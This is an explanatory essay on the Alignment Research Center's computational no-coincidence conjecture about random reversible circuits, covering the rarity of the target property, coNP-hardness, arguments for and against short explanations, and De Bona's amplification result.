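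The conjecture also depends on P being rare. V has to accept every circuit with P, so if more than 1% of random circuits had P, no verifier could meet both conditions. Hilton says that if the share of circuits with P did not tend to zero, calling P an outrageous coincidence would no longer make sense, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

One reason to expect P to be rare is that random reversible circuits seem to be pseudorandom, meaning that no polynomial-time test can distinguish them from random permutations by looking at inputs and outputs. Nobody had proved this when ARC published its conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues make an assumption of this kind in their research on hiding how a program works. Their assumption builds on a conjecture by Gowers, who introduced random reversible circuits in 1996. But pseudorandomness would not settle how rare P is. In a random permutation,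 only one in 2^n of the relevant inputs is a hit, so a polynomial-time test would almost never find one and could not tell whether any existed.

A weaker property, which researchers have proved for several kinds of circuit, is more useful here. A random circuit is approximately k-wise independent if its outputs on any k different inputs have almost the same joint distribution as those of a random permutation. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, proved that certain circuits on m wires achieve this with an error of at most 2^(−mk). Independence between pairs of inputs, k = 2, is enough to bound the probability of P:

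1. Let X be the number of hits. Its mean is 2^n, up to a negligible error.
2. If the outputs were exactly pairwise independent in this sense, the variance of X would be at most 2^n, because hits in a random permutation are very slightly negatively correlated.
3. With m = 3n and k = 2, the error for each pair of inputs is at most 2^(−6n). There are fewer than 2^(4n) pairs, so together they change the result by at most about 2^(−2n).
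4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that X is 0 is at most its variance divided by the square of its mean. This is about 2^n/2^(2n) = 2^(−n).

This bound falls below 1% at n = 7. It is far weaker than e^(−2^n), but it does not rely on treating the circuit as a random permutation.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites Gay and colleagues to establish that P is rare. But the theorem used above is about "brickwork" circuits, in which the wires lie in a row and the gates act on neighboring wires in a fixed pattern, whereas ARC's circuits group the wires at random in every layer. A second theorem by Gay and colleagues, for wires arranged in a grid, also uses a fixed pattern, and its error of 2^(−2√(3n)) is too large for the argument.

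Other results allow random wiring but place one gate at a time. For these circuits, *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) shows that about n² gates are enough for our purposes, ignoring logarithmic factors. ARC's circuits have n³ gates, so it would be surprising if they mixed less thoroughly. Gay and colleagues also bound how quickly single gates on random wires mix the bits. A layer of n such gates mixes at least as fast as one gate, so their bound applies to ARC's layout if the number of layers is a large enough multiple of n². This does not show that n² layers are enough, but ARC only requires the circuits to be deep enough to mix well, and a few more layers would not change the spirit of the conjecture.

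### Earlier versions

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 after trying several simpler settings. Hilton describes the first, which was counting triangles in random graphs. The graph has three groups of n vertices, and each of the 3n² possible edges between different groups is present with probability about 1/√n. If n is 10,000 and the probability is exactly 1%, the graph has a million triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,000.

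In this version, the outrageous coincidence is having more than about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. For n = 10,000, n^1.75 is ten million. If triangle counts followed a normal distribution, we would not expect any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have that many triangles when n is large. The verifier has to run in linear time, since a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles.

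The no-coincidence principle holds here, with advice no longer than a constant times the number of edges. A large surplus of triangles can come from only a few sources. There may be too many edges, or the edges may be too concentrated on certain vertices, and V can detect both by counting. Otherwise, the edges between two of the groups must follow a pattern too strong for a random graph. The advice string can encode this pattern as a numerical weight for each vertex in those groups, and V can check it in one pass through the edges.

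Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents. Computing a permanent is #P-hard, but a verifier could recognize a surprisingly large one without computing it. Hilton says ARC found the reason for these results relatively uninteresting and concluded that the settings were not rich enough. ARC then moved on to circuits, which can express many more kinds of structure.

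ARC's first version for circuits was about ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for rejecting it:

- **Random circuits do not behave like random functions.** Many natural distributions consist mostly of circuits that give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 is no surprise. AND and OR gates lose information. Once two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer, all later layers treat them identically, and in a deep circuit nearly all inputs eventually merge in this way.
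- **V would not need advice.** Even with a better distribution, V could run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1. A random function passes seven such tests with a probability of only 1/128, so this would already satisfy the 99% condition.

The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that no input gives an output of all zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each input would give all zeros with probability 2^(−n), so the expected number of such inputs would be 2^n. V could no longer rely on sampling, because finding such an input would take about 2^n attempts. But random circuits of this kind still tend to give the same output on every input. That constant output is very unlikely to be all zeros, so the supposed coincidence would hold for most of these circuits.

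Reversible circuits solve this problem because bijections never map two inputs to the same output. They also keep the second version's advantage, since a hit is just as hard to find by sampling. ARC is not committed to this wording either, and would revise it if someone found a clever way for V to succeed by sampling.

### The choice of gates

Some choices of gates would also make the conjecture trivial. For example, the random circuits could contain only Toffoli gates, which flip a bit only when two others are both 1. Every such circuit would leave an input of all zeros unchanged. This input is a hit, so none of the circuits would have property P.

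V could then ignore the advice, run the circuit on all zeros, and accept unless the output ended in n zeros. It would accept every circuit with P and reject every random circuit, so the conjecture would be true without anyone explaining anything. The same problem occurs with the Fredkin gate, another standard reversible gate, which swaps two bits if a third is 1.

ARC's distribution avoids this by using all 40,320 bijections, seven eighths of which send 000 to something else. The results of Gay and colleagues also hold for a smaller set of gates, which change one bit depending on the other two. This set includes Toffoli gates, but also a gate that always flips the bit, so the circuits can change an all-zeros input.

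### Why 99% and not 100%

If V had to reject every circuit without P, it would accept exactly the circuits that have P. The advice string would then be a certificate for P, and deciding whether a circuit has P would be in NP. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that this version of the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

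The 99% in the original wording cannot literally be raised to 100%, because some random circuits have P and V must accept them. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* therefore states a version whose percentage covers only random circuits without P. Hilton considers the two versions equivalent as long as the share of random circuits with P tends to zero.

The question is in coNP because a single hit proves that a circuit lacks P. To show that it is also coNP-hard, ARC starts with any Boolean circuit D that has n input bits and one output bit, and builds a new circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The new circuit flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and otherwise changes nothing. Applying it twice restores the original input, so it is a bijection.

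An input ends in n zeros if z is all zeros. The output then also ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. ARC's post reverses this in a footnote, stating that P holds if and only if D is satisfiable, which would make deciding P NP-hard. With the correction, any method of deciding P would also decide whether a circuit is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-complete.

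This argument defines the new circuit by what it computes, so the circuit still has to be built from small reversible gates. Reversible circuits usually store intermediate results on spare wires that start at 0. Here, every wire is part of the input, and the first 2n can start with any values. Jordan dealt with a similar difficulty in his proof about equivalent circuits by using Barrington's theorem, which shows how to evaluate a formula by rearranging the bits on only five wires.

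The method works because the order of two rearrangements can matter. To test whether conditions A and B both hold, the circuit applies a rearrangement α if A holds, then another, β, if B holds. It then undoes α if A holds, and then undoes β if B holds. If either condition fails, the rearrangements cancel out. If both hold, a suitable choice of α and β leaves the five bits shifted around a cycle. For larger formulas, the circuit repeats this step at each level.

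*Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (2026) adapts Jordan's construction so that it needs no wire with a known starting value. Given a formula with m variables, written as a list of clauses that must all be true, the adapted construction produces a circuit of Toffoli and NOT gates on m + 5 wires. The circuit leaves the variables unchanged. If the formula is true, it shifts the bits on the other five wires around a cycle, and otherwise it does nothing.

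This construction gives another proof that deciding P is coNP-hard. One of the five wires is among the last n wires of a larger circuit, and the other four are among the first 2n, along with the variables. The wire among the last n starts with a NOT gate, which changes it from 0 to 1 if the input ends in n zeros. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the 1 stays where it is and the circuit has P. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the cycle replaces the 1 with a bit from one of the first 2n wires. That bit can be 0, and then the output ends in n zeros, so the circuit lacks P.

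The 99% version is much less demanding because most random objects look random in many ways at once. Hilton's example is a long random string of bits. We can be confident that between 49.9% and 50.1% of the bits are 0s and that the string has no very long stretch of alternating 0s and 1s, even though some strings break both rules. Unusual circuits are similarly rare, so V can accept any circuit with an unusual feature that might lead to P, without checking whether it does. For example, V could count the different types of gate and accept immediately if the proportions were too far from those in a random circuit. The closer the required percentage is to 100%, the fewer circuits V can accept in this way.

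Some of these false positives are unavoidable if the conjecture is true for the reason the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has in mind. ARC describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and has no recognizable structure in how it treats the other 2n. Only those 2n bits determine whether an input is a hit, so the circuit has P with a probability of about 37%, like a random permutation on 2n wires. V must accept all such circuits that have P. If the unchanged bits are their only recognizable structure, V has to accept them on that basis, so it will also accept the roughly 63% that lack P. This does not violate the second condition, because hardly any random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

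The same leniency prevents the hardness proof from refuting the conjecture. In the circuits built from formulas, all but one of the last n wires pass through no gates. Almost no random circuit leaves any of these wires untouched, so V can accept every circuit that does, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

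## The case that every such circuit has a short explanation

### From improbability to structure

Eric Neyman, Jacob Hilton and Paul Christiano have all worked at ARC, and they believe the conjecture without having a proof. Complexity theorists have other grounds for most of their conjectures. The Alignment Research Center bases its belief on the intuition behind Gowers's principle, and the argument has four steps:

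1. For the purpose of estimating how likely P is, a random reversible circuit behaves like a random permutation, which has P with probability about e^(−2^n).
2. Once n reaches 17, this probability is so small that we would expect no circuit of n³ gates to have P by chance.
3. Some circuits of that size do have P. For each of them, it was a mistake to treat the circuit as a random permutation.
4. Something about how the circuit is built makes it a mistake. This is the structure that explains P, and a short text can describe it.

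Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, because someone could know that a circuit is untypical without being able to say how. ARC believes there is a formal language for the kinds of structure that can produce P, much as there is one for proofs.

The conjecture requires structure that V can check in polynomial time, and a short description does not always provide it. Circuits with P are rare, so one could list them all and identify each by its position, which takes fewer bits than writing out the circuit. But V could not use the position, because it would have to test an astronomical number of circuits to reconstruct the list.

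The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a reason to expect that descriptions of structure need not be long. If an object had much more structure than its size, not counting redundant structure, that would be another outrageous coincidence. For example, there are 2^m circuits that take m bits to write down. If 2m independent special features each have a 50% chance of appearing in a random circuit, the expected number of these circuits with all 2m features is 2^(−m).

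The same post suggests treating structure as compression, in the hope that whenever structure makes an estimator wrong, a shorter program can quickly rebuild the whole object. This leads to a simple candidate for V, which runs the advice string as a program for a fixed polynomial time and accepts if the program outputs C and is at least 8 bits shorter than C. There are too few programs that short to produce more than 1 in 128 random circuits, so the 99% condition holds automatically. Requiring a saving of n bits would make the share exponentially small, and Neyman suspects that the conjecture is true even with that stricter limit.

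The other condition is then that every circuit with P can be compressed in this way. If every gate on a wire copies or flips its bit, as in the earlier example, the program saves about five bits for each of the n² gates. A proof that all other circuits with P are compressible would also prove the conjecture.

### Bits of selection

One objection is that many facts about computations have no deeper reason. A program chosen at random may halt after exactly 100 steps, and perhaps nobody can explain this except by running it. Hilton answers by comparing how improbable a fact is with how much choice went into stating it. Choosing one of 2^n possibilities takes n bits of selection, which can easily turn up a coincidence with a probability of about 2^(−n), but not one that is far less likely. Under Hilton's version of the principle, a coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely for selection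 to account for it.

There are about a billion 30-bit programs. If each has a 2^(−60) chance of behaving in some striking way, the expected number that do is about one billionth, so even one example would need an explanation. Similarly, someone who searched every reversible circuit with n = 17 and found one with P would still have about 77,100 bits of coincidence to explain.

This also makes sense of Gowers's examples from the digits of π. The block 626433 is a coincidence of about 20 bits, but specifying its six digits also takes about 20 bits, so no surprise remains. Six zeros take far fewer bits to describe, so they are still surprising. Hilton does not know whether Gowers had quite the same idea in mind.

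Christiano reasons similarly about explanations of neural networks in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. Christiano hopes that one explanation of a network will be enough to answer typical questions about it. But if someone picks a very specific question that takes n bits to state, the estimator may need another n bits of advice.

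### Chebyshev's bias

A reason can be convincing long before anyone has a proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes seem to leave remainder 3 more often than remainder 1 when divided by 4. Up to ten million, 332,398 primes leave remainder 3 and 332,180 leave remainder 1. The difference of 218 is smaller than the same number of coin tosses would usually produce, but remainder 3 is ahead surprisingly often. Remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861 and soon loses it. If coin tosses decided the remainders, each would lead about half the time in the long run, measured on a logarithmic scale.

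The heuristic that the primes have to balance their own squares also predicts the size of the lead. Each square counts as half a prime, because the natural formula for counting primes gives each power p^k a weight of 1/k. There are 445 odd primes whose squares are below ten million, which suggests a lead of about 223. The lead fluctuates, so the prediction is not always this close. At one million, it is 84 and the actual lead is 147.

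In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak proved, under two assumptions, that remainder 3 leads about 99.6% of the time on the logarithmic scale. One assumption was the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of certain functions that encode the primes. The other was that the heights of these zeros are linearly independent, so that no whole-number multiples of them cancel out. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the first assumption in November 2026. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) describes the proof, which is about 17 million lines long in the proof assistant Lean and passed all four of Rubinstein's checks. The proof does not cover linear independence, so it does not by itself make the 1994 result unconditional.

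The heuristic reason takes only a few sentences, while the formal proof of one of the two assumptions takes millions of lines. This is why ARC does not require the advice string to be a proof. Mathematicians find the heuristic reason convincing, but V would need an exact rule for recognizing such reasons.

### The record of mathematics and physics

In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, Christiano writes that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers "philosophically bold" but very likely true. The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is feasible, and he gives this less than even odds.

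Christiano supports the first bet with cases where people run a computational experiment and try to predict the result by reasoning about how the computation works. They might simulate billiard balls, count primes among random numbers, or test whether a search algorithm can solve random logic problems. Their first prediction is often wrong; the balls may gather on one side of the table, or an algorithm predicted to succeed 1% of the time may succeed 99% of the time. But Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the computation well enough for their reasoning to roughly match the result. He thinks most mathematicians and physicists believe some form of this.

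The first bet is broader than the conjecture because it covers every kind of computation and requires numerical predictions. A counterexample to the conjecture would be evidence against the bet, since it would show that circuits can have a very surprising property with no short explanation.

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, recalls that the team also went through many famous theorems and conjectures, and could nearly always find a heuristic reason that seemed about as simple as the statement. They disagreed about two theorems. One is the solution of the Basel problem, that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6. The other is Jacobi's four-square theorem, which gives the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. Matolcsi was not convinced that the simplest reasons for these are as simple as the theorems, but he could not settle the question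 without a formal measure of simplicity.

He was more worried by the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. When Matolcsi wrote, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but the ARC team had found no simple argument for it.

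A naive estimate suggests that Hadamard matrices should not exist beyond small sizes. Two random rows of length n agree in exactly half of their positions with probability about √(2/(πn)), and an n × n array has n(n−1)/2 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is below one at size 16 and keeps falling as the size increases. Correcting for parity delays the drop below one until size 40. Yet mathematicians have constructed Hadamard matrices of many much larger sizes. Each construction explains why the matrices exist at the sizes it covers, but none of those known when Matolcsi wrote covered every multiple of 4. In his view, ARC is committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found. He calls this an awkward belief for an alignment agenda to depend on.

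Even a perfect record of finding explanations would be weaker evidence than it seems. DeDeo suspects that mathematicians' experience is selective, and the same concern applies to Christiano's examples from physics, since a physicist who can't explain a result may move on to another experiment. Odd numerical facts that nobody has explained also seldom appear in textbooks.

Selection doesn't account for the whole record. Chebyshev's bias was well known for decades before Rubinstein and Sarnak explained how strong it is, so people took an interest in it before they could explain it. However, Christiano himself calls machine learning an exception to the record, since nobody can derive its surprising results from how the models work. He attributes this to the complexity of the models, but we would see the same thing if some computations had no good explanation.

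### Experiments on small circuits

Choosing circuits at random prevents human taste from influencing the selection. After ARC published the conjecture, a reader asked why a circuit drawn uniformly from all those that satisfy P should have a short heuristic argument. ARC replied that it had tried this with small reversible circuits, and that anyone looking at them could immediately see the structure responsible for P.

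However, we should expect this result even if the conjecture is false. The reader's question was about circuits with n layers of gates. In such a circuit, each of the last n wires has a probability of ½ × 35^(−n) of passing only through gates that copy or flip its bit, with an odd number of flips. When n = 4, the chance that at least one of the four wires does so is about one in 750,000, while a random permutation of the same size has P with a probability of less than one in eight million. This one kind of structure is therefore about ten times as common as chance cases at n = 4, and the ratio grows rapidly with n.

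Uniformly sampled circuits with P will nearly always have it for the most common reasons, but the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including any whose structure is rare and hard to see. Large circuits can also do computations that need more than a few gates, such as multiplying long numbers or computing a hash function. ARC accepts that its experiments do not settle what happens as circuits grow. Its confidence about large circuits comes mainly from the argument that P is too improbable to occur without structure.

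### Obfuscated circuits

Cryptography seems to offer an easy way to construct a counterexample. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit so that it still computes the same function but is hard to understand. Canetti and colleagues propose obfuscating reversible circuits by making many small random changes that each preserve the function, such as inserting a gate followed by its inverse or replacing a short sequence of gates with an equivalent one. If we apply enough of these changes to the circuit that flips every bit, the result still has P, but the reason may be completely hidden. If no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the result from a random circuit, V cannot do so without help.

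But the advice string can contain the original circuit and every random choice the obfuscator made. V can then repeat the obfuscation, check that the result is exactly C, and check that the original circuit flips every bit. An obfuscator that runs in polynomial time makes at most polynomially many random choices, so the advice is short enough. The conjecture only requires this advice to exist, even though it may be infeasible to find from C alone.

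This method does not make V accept too many random circuits either. Each change preserves the circuit's function, so every circuit that V accepts this way has P, and few random circuits have P.

The situation is less clear if the original circuit has only some unusual feature that might lead to P. Some of the many ways to rewrite a random circuit may produce such a feature. V would then have to compare how unusual the feature is with the number of bits of choice in the advice, as in Hilton's argument about selection.

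The list of random choices may also be much longer than the obfuscated circuit. The conjecture allows this, because the advice can have any polynomial length. But the compression verifier would reject a list that long. The list would also be too long for the stricter version of the conjecture, in which the advice is roughly proportional to the size of the circuit, and which ARC also thinks is probably true. For either the verifier or the stricter version, obfuscated circuits would need an explanation shorter than their full history.

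The Alignment Research Center also allows explanations of a neural network to use the network's training history. In one version of its plan, the program that builds the explanation receives the same random seed as the program that trains the network. Suppose the training program tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is extreme purely by luck. The explanation can then include this selection process, even though the finished network has no structure that accounts for the extreme average.

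Obfuscation therefore gives no immediate counterexample if the original circuit satisfies P for a reason that V can check. The reply does not cover circuits that satisfy P but were not made by obfuscating such a circuit.

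## The case that some circuits have no short explanation

### Who doubts the conjecture

Neyman, who studied in Columbia University's theory group and has discussed the conjecture with a few professors of theoretical computer science, reports that many people in the field think it is false. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk published in December 2025, Scott Aaronson says he is skeptical. He suspects that when a system has the unlikely property, it may by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason", but he does not argue for this in detail. He was discussing a version of the conjecture for neural networks, where the property is that every input makes at least one output positive, but the same worry applies to reversible circuits.

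The hunch is about the last step of ARC's argument, which goes from the existence of structure to the existence of a short text that describes it. When someone obfuscates a circuit, the obfuscator's random choices can serve as the advice string. If a circuit is just as hard to understand but nobody obfuscated it, there may be no such choices to use.

A single circuit could not refute the conjecture, because V could have it on a built-in list. The conjecture is false only if every polynomial-time verifier that accepts all circuits with P also accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Many random circuits would then have any checkable feature that all circuits with P share.

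Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture being false would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models. Its falsity alone would not establish this, because V has to accept every circuit with P, and even a very sparse family of exceptions would make the conjecture false.

One reader of ARC's post expected the conjecture to fail for a simpler reason: with enough chances, some coincidence will happen by luck. The earlier count of chance cases shows that this is very unlikely once n reaches 17, and the expected number falls so fast as n grows that adding all larger sizes hardly changes the total. A skeptic therefore needs circuits that have P because of their structure, but whose structure can't be described to V in a short text.

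### Truths with no reason behind them

Another reader argued that the general no-coincidence principle is almost certainly false. Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before they break, and some theorems have only astronomically long proofs. The reader thought it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never happened together.

A famous pattern of this kind involves the logarithmic integral li(n), a smooth estimate of the number of primes up to n. The estimate is too high for every n that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Stanley Skewes showed that the first switch comes before e^(e^(e^79)). Later work lowered this bound to about 1.4 × 10^316. DeDeo lists the first switch as an apparent counterexample to Gowers's principle, because it was extremely unlikely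 to occur at any particular value and nobody has found a reason why it occurs where it does.

The example is weaker than it looks. The first crossing had to have some value, so the value is no more of a coincidence than the digits 626433 in π. The crossing comes surprisingly late, but the squares of primes explain this, as they do Chebyshev's bias. The count that li(n) naturally estimates includes these squares, so the number of primes alone is usually less than li(n). Under assumptions like those they used for Chebyshev's bias, Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated that the number of primes exceeds li(n) only about 0.000026% of the time on the logarithmic scale.

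The reader's point about long proofs comes from Gödel's speed-up theorem, which says that some statements have short proofs in one formal system but only enormously long ones in a weaker system. Let S be a consistent formal system, and consider the statement "this statement has no proof in S shorter than 10^100 symbols". If the statement had such a proof, it would be false and S would be inconsistent, so it must be true. S can prove it by checking every shorter text, but that proof is at least 10^100 symbols long. Our argument takes a few lines, but S cannot use it because it relies on the consistency of S.

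A statement can therefore have a short reason even if it has no short proof in a given system. Hilton draws the same distinction in his reply to the reader, where he says that a reason can be a heuristic argument and mentions John Conway's word "probvious" for a statement that has a convincing one. Likewise, the advice string given to V does not have to be a proof.

The reader answered that any fixed system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel statements, which would look like coincidences. For V, such a statement would be a circuit that has P exactly when no advice string makes V accept it. If no advice string did, the circuit would have P and V would violate the conjecture's first condition. So some advice string must make V accept it, which means the circuit lacks P. The conjecture allows V to accept circuits that lack P, as long as this is rare among random circuits. It is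 also unclear whether anyone could build the Gödel circuit. It would have to contain V's entire computation on the circuit itself, which would normally take more steps than the circuit has gates.

The reader also appealed to computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that for many processes there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run them. On this view, most true statements about computations have no shorter explanation than checking that they are true. The reader's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, that takes 15,000 bits to specify and has run for 15,000 steps without stopping. It would be a mistake to conclude that it will never stop. The reader thinks that mathematicians use taste to avoid such arbitrary cases, and that no algorithm could replace taste, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program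 will halt.

Hilton answers by counting bits of selection instead of relying on taste. The choice among 2^15,000 automata can account for a coincidence of about 15,000 bits, such as an automaton that stops just after the test ends, but the choice of circuit cannot account for property P.

This answers the objection about arbitrary facts, but it does not rule out irreducible circuits. Suppose a circuit has P and the only way to find out is to try all 2^(2n) relevant inputs. The circuit would be untypical, but there might be no short explanation of how. Someone who thinks such circuits exist can accept everything Hilton says about selection and still doubt that every untypical circuit has a short explanation.

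### Reasons that have to be efficient proofs

DeDeo's objection is more precise because it uses results about the length of proofs. He calls his version of Gowers's principle the weak no-coincidence principle because the reason for an outrageous coincidence only has to be a reasonably efficient proof. The proof doesn't have to be illuminating in any other way.

A tautology is a formula that is true for every setting of its variables. In a propositional proof system, every tautology has a proof, no other formula does, and an algorithm can check any proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. If NP and coNP differ, every such system has tautologies whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. DeDeo cites a theorem by Uwe Schöning showing that there are exponentially many of these hard tautologies. According to other work he cites, adding axioms does not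 eliminate them unless each hard tautology gets an axiom about as long as itself. There also seems to be no efficient way to recognize hard tautologies.

This makes it puzzling that mathematicians so often find proofs of the statements they believe. DeDeo considers two explanations:

- **Good reasons do not always come with efficient proofs.** His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote in 2024. Its many unexpected consequences in other fields gave mathematicians a reason to believe it, but no promise of an efficient proof. The difficulty is that mathematicians also use their beliefs to decide what to prove next, and a lemma they cannot prove is usually of little use. The principle's success as a guide is therefore some evidence that reasons and proofs go together.
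- **The principle is only a useful rule of thumb.** Mathematicians may then be avoiding whole areas that depend on truths without efficient proofs. DeDeo calls such truths "alien lemmas" and suggests that computers might find some of them. But the proofs would be incompressible as well as long, so they would give little guidance about where to look next.

For circuits, the weak principle holds exactly when NP equals coNP. If some fixed proof system had a polynomial-length proof of P for every circuit with P, then NP would equal coNP, because deciding P is coNP-hard. So if NP and coNP differ, then for any proof system, some circuits with P have no short proof of it, even though P is an outrageous coincidence by ARC's standard.

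DeDeo's argument therefore refutes the claim that every such coincidence has an efficient proof. ARC's conjecture survives the argument only because V may accept a circuit without a proof, and so may be wrong about some circuits. How much this helps depends on whether allowing these errors makes V's task fundamentally easier.

### From 99% towards 100%

Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist and independent researcher, examined this question in his March 2025 post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. The post shows that, with one extra assumption, the 99% version implies versions with percentages arbitrarily close to 100%. With no errors, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. A sufficiently efficient way to remove the errors would therefore be strong evidence that the 99% version is false too.

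De Bona uses the version in which the percentage covers only circuits without P. Suppose that a verifier V satisfies it. The first round of his construction works as follows:

1. Let V0 be the set of circuits that V accepts with some advice string. It contains every circuit with P and at most 1% of the circuits without P. Call the circuits in V0 that lack P false positives.
2. Every false positive has a short certificate, which consists of an advice string that V accepts and a hit that proves the circuit lacks P. The question "is this circuit a false positive?" is therefore in NP.
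3. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so any question in NP translates into it. This means there is a polynomial-time algorithm f0, called a reduction, that turns each circuit C into a circuit f0(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.
4. A new verifier takes two advice strings. It accepts C only if V accepts C with one of them and f0(C) with the other. Let V1 be the set of circuits that it accepts.
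5. If C has P, it is not a false positive, so f0(C) also has P and V accepts both circuits. V1 therefore still contains every circuit with P.
6. If C is a false positive, f0(C) lacks P. The new verifier accepts C only if V is wrong about f0(C) as well.

The new verifier makes no mistakes that V did not make, and it corrects some of V's mistakes unless V is wrong about f0(C) every time. De Bona rules out this exception with an extra assumption, which he calls Reduction-Regularity. It says that there is a fixed δ between 0 and 1 that works for every NP set made up of circuits without P and containing at most 1% of all circuits without P. For each such set, there is a polynomial-time reduction that, when applied to random circuits, sends at least a fraction δ of its outputs that lack P outside the set.

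Applying this to the false positives reduces their share from 1% to at most (1 − δ) × 1%. Repeating the construction with V1 in place of V0 and a new reduction f1 lowers the share by the same factor again. After m rounds, the share is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)^m, so enough rounds bring it below any positive ε. Getting it below one in a million takes 14 rounds if δ is 1/2 and 88 if δ is 0.1.

The verifier's time limit grows much faster than the number of rounds. If a reduction takes time s^γ on a circuit of size s, its output can also have size s^γ, and the verifier has to process this larger circuit. Each round therefore multiplies the exponent in the time limit by γ. With γ = 2, 14 rounds multiply it by 16,384. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed ε, but De Bona's limits on the running time and the advice length both grow exponentially in 1/ε. He also assumes that γ stays the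 same in every round, which he notes might be too optimistic.

The construction does not lead to NP = coNP, because removing every possible error for circuits of all sizes would take infinitely many rounds, and no single polynomial would then bound the running time.

The result also depends heavily on Reduction-Regularity. The construction that proves P coNP-hard leaves all but one of the last n wires untouched, and V may accept every circuit with this feature. If f0 used that construction, V would accept every f0(C), and the second test would remove no false positives. De Bona considers the possibility that false positives always lead to more false positives. He suggests building the reduction in several stages, for example by first translating the question into one about satisfiability, which would probably remove the structure that caused V's false positives. But the last stage still has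 to produce a reversible circuit, and it may introduce a recognizable feature of its own. Reduction-Regularity requires, for each verifier that comes up, a reduction whose outputs do not all share a feature that the verifier accepts.

De Bona finds the assumption quite reasonable and suggests testing it with experiments. He also points out that the argument only needs infinitely many rounds, not every round, to reduce the errors by the factor 1 − δ. Hilton replies that he does not see why the assumption should be true, though he might need to think about it more.

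Neyman had already guessed that 99% could be replaced by 1 − ε, at a cost that might be exponential in 1/ε. Hilton found the amplified version plausible if the cost may grow that fast, and said that even a proof without the extra assumption would not significantly lower his confidence.

A faster amplification would be a bigger problem for ARC. De Bona described a stronger assumption, in which a fraction δ of the outputs that lack P must fall outside the original set V0 in every round. If the reductions also stayed equally fast, he thought the verifier's time limit would grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). In another reply, ARC pointed out that there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so ε could be less than one divided by their number while log(1/ε) remained polynomial. The verifier would then make no mistakes, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC thought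 it unlikely that anyone could easily show this equivalence. De Bona agreed it was quite optimistic to assume the reductions would stay equally fast.

De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, which would also imply that P and NP differ. He says the amplified version should make people less confident in the conjecture, but he can't tell by how much. Someone who shares Hilton's intuitions need not become much less confident. The amplified version seriously conflicts with standard beliefs in complexity theory only under the stronger assumption, which nobody has given a good reason to accept.

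### Rudich's demi-bits

In 1997, Steven Rudich made a conjecture about another kind of nondeterministic test, meaning an efficient test that may use an advice string. The conjecture concerns generators, which are efficient functions G that turn a string of n bits into a longer string of m bits. A generator has at most 2^n outputs, so most strings of m bits are not outputs. If m = 10n, a random m-bit string is an output with probability at most 2^(−9n).

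A test to certify that a string y is not an output of G reads y and an advice string, and must never accept an output of G. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2026) defines G as a secure demi-bits generator if no such test of limited size accepts a noticeable fraction of all strings. Rudich conjectured that such generators exist, even against tests of size 2^(n^c) for some c > 0. His conjecture requires only m = n + 1, and he proposed a specific generator based on the subset sum problem.

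Both conjectures are about separating structured objects from random ones with the help of advice, but they allow opposite kinds of error:

| | Rudich's conjecture | ARC's conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Structured objects | Outputs of G | Circuits with property P |
| Structured objects the test accepts | None | All |
| Random objects the test accepts | At least a noticeable fraction | At most 1% |
| What the conjecture says | For some G, no such test exists | Such a test exists |

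A successful test in Rudich's case accepts a large set that contains none of the structured objects, while one in ARC's case accepts a small set that contains all of them.

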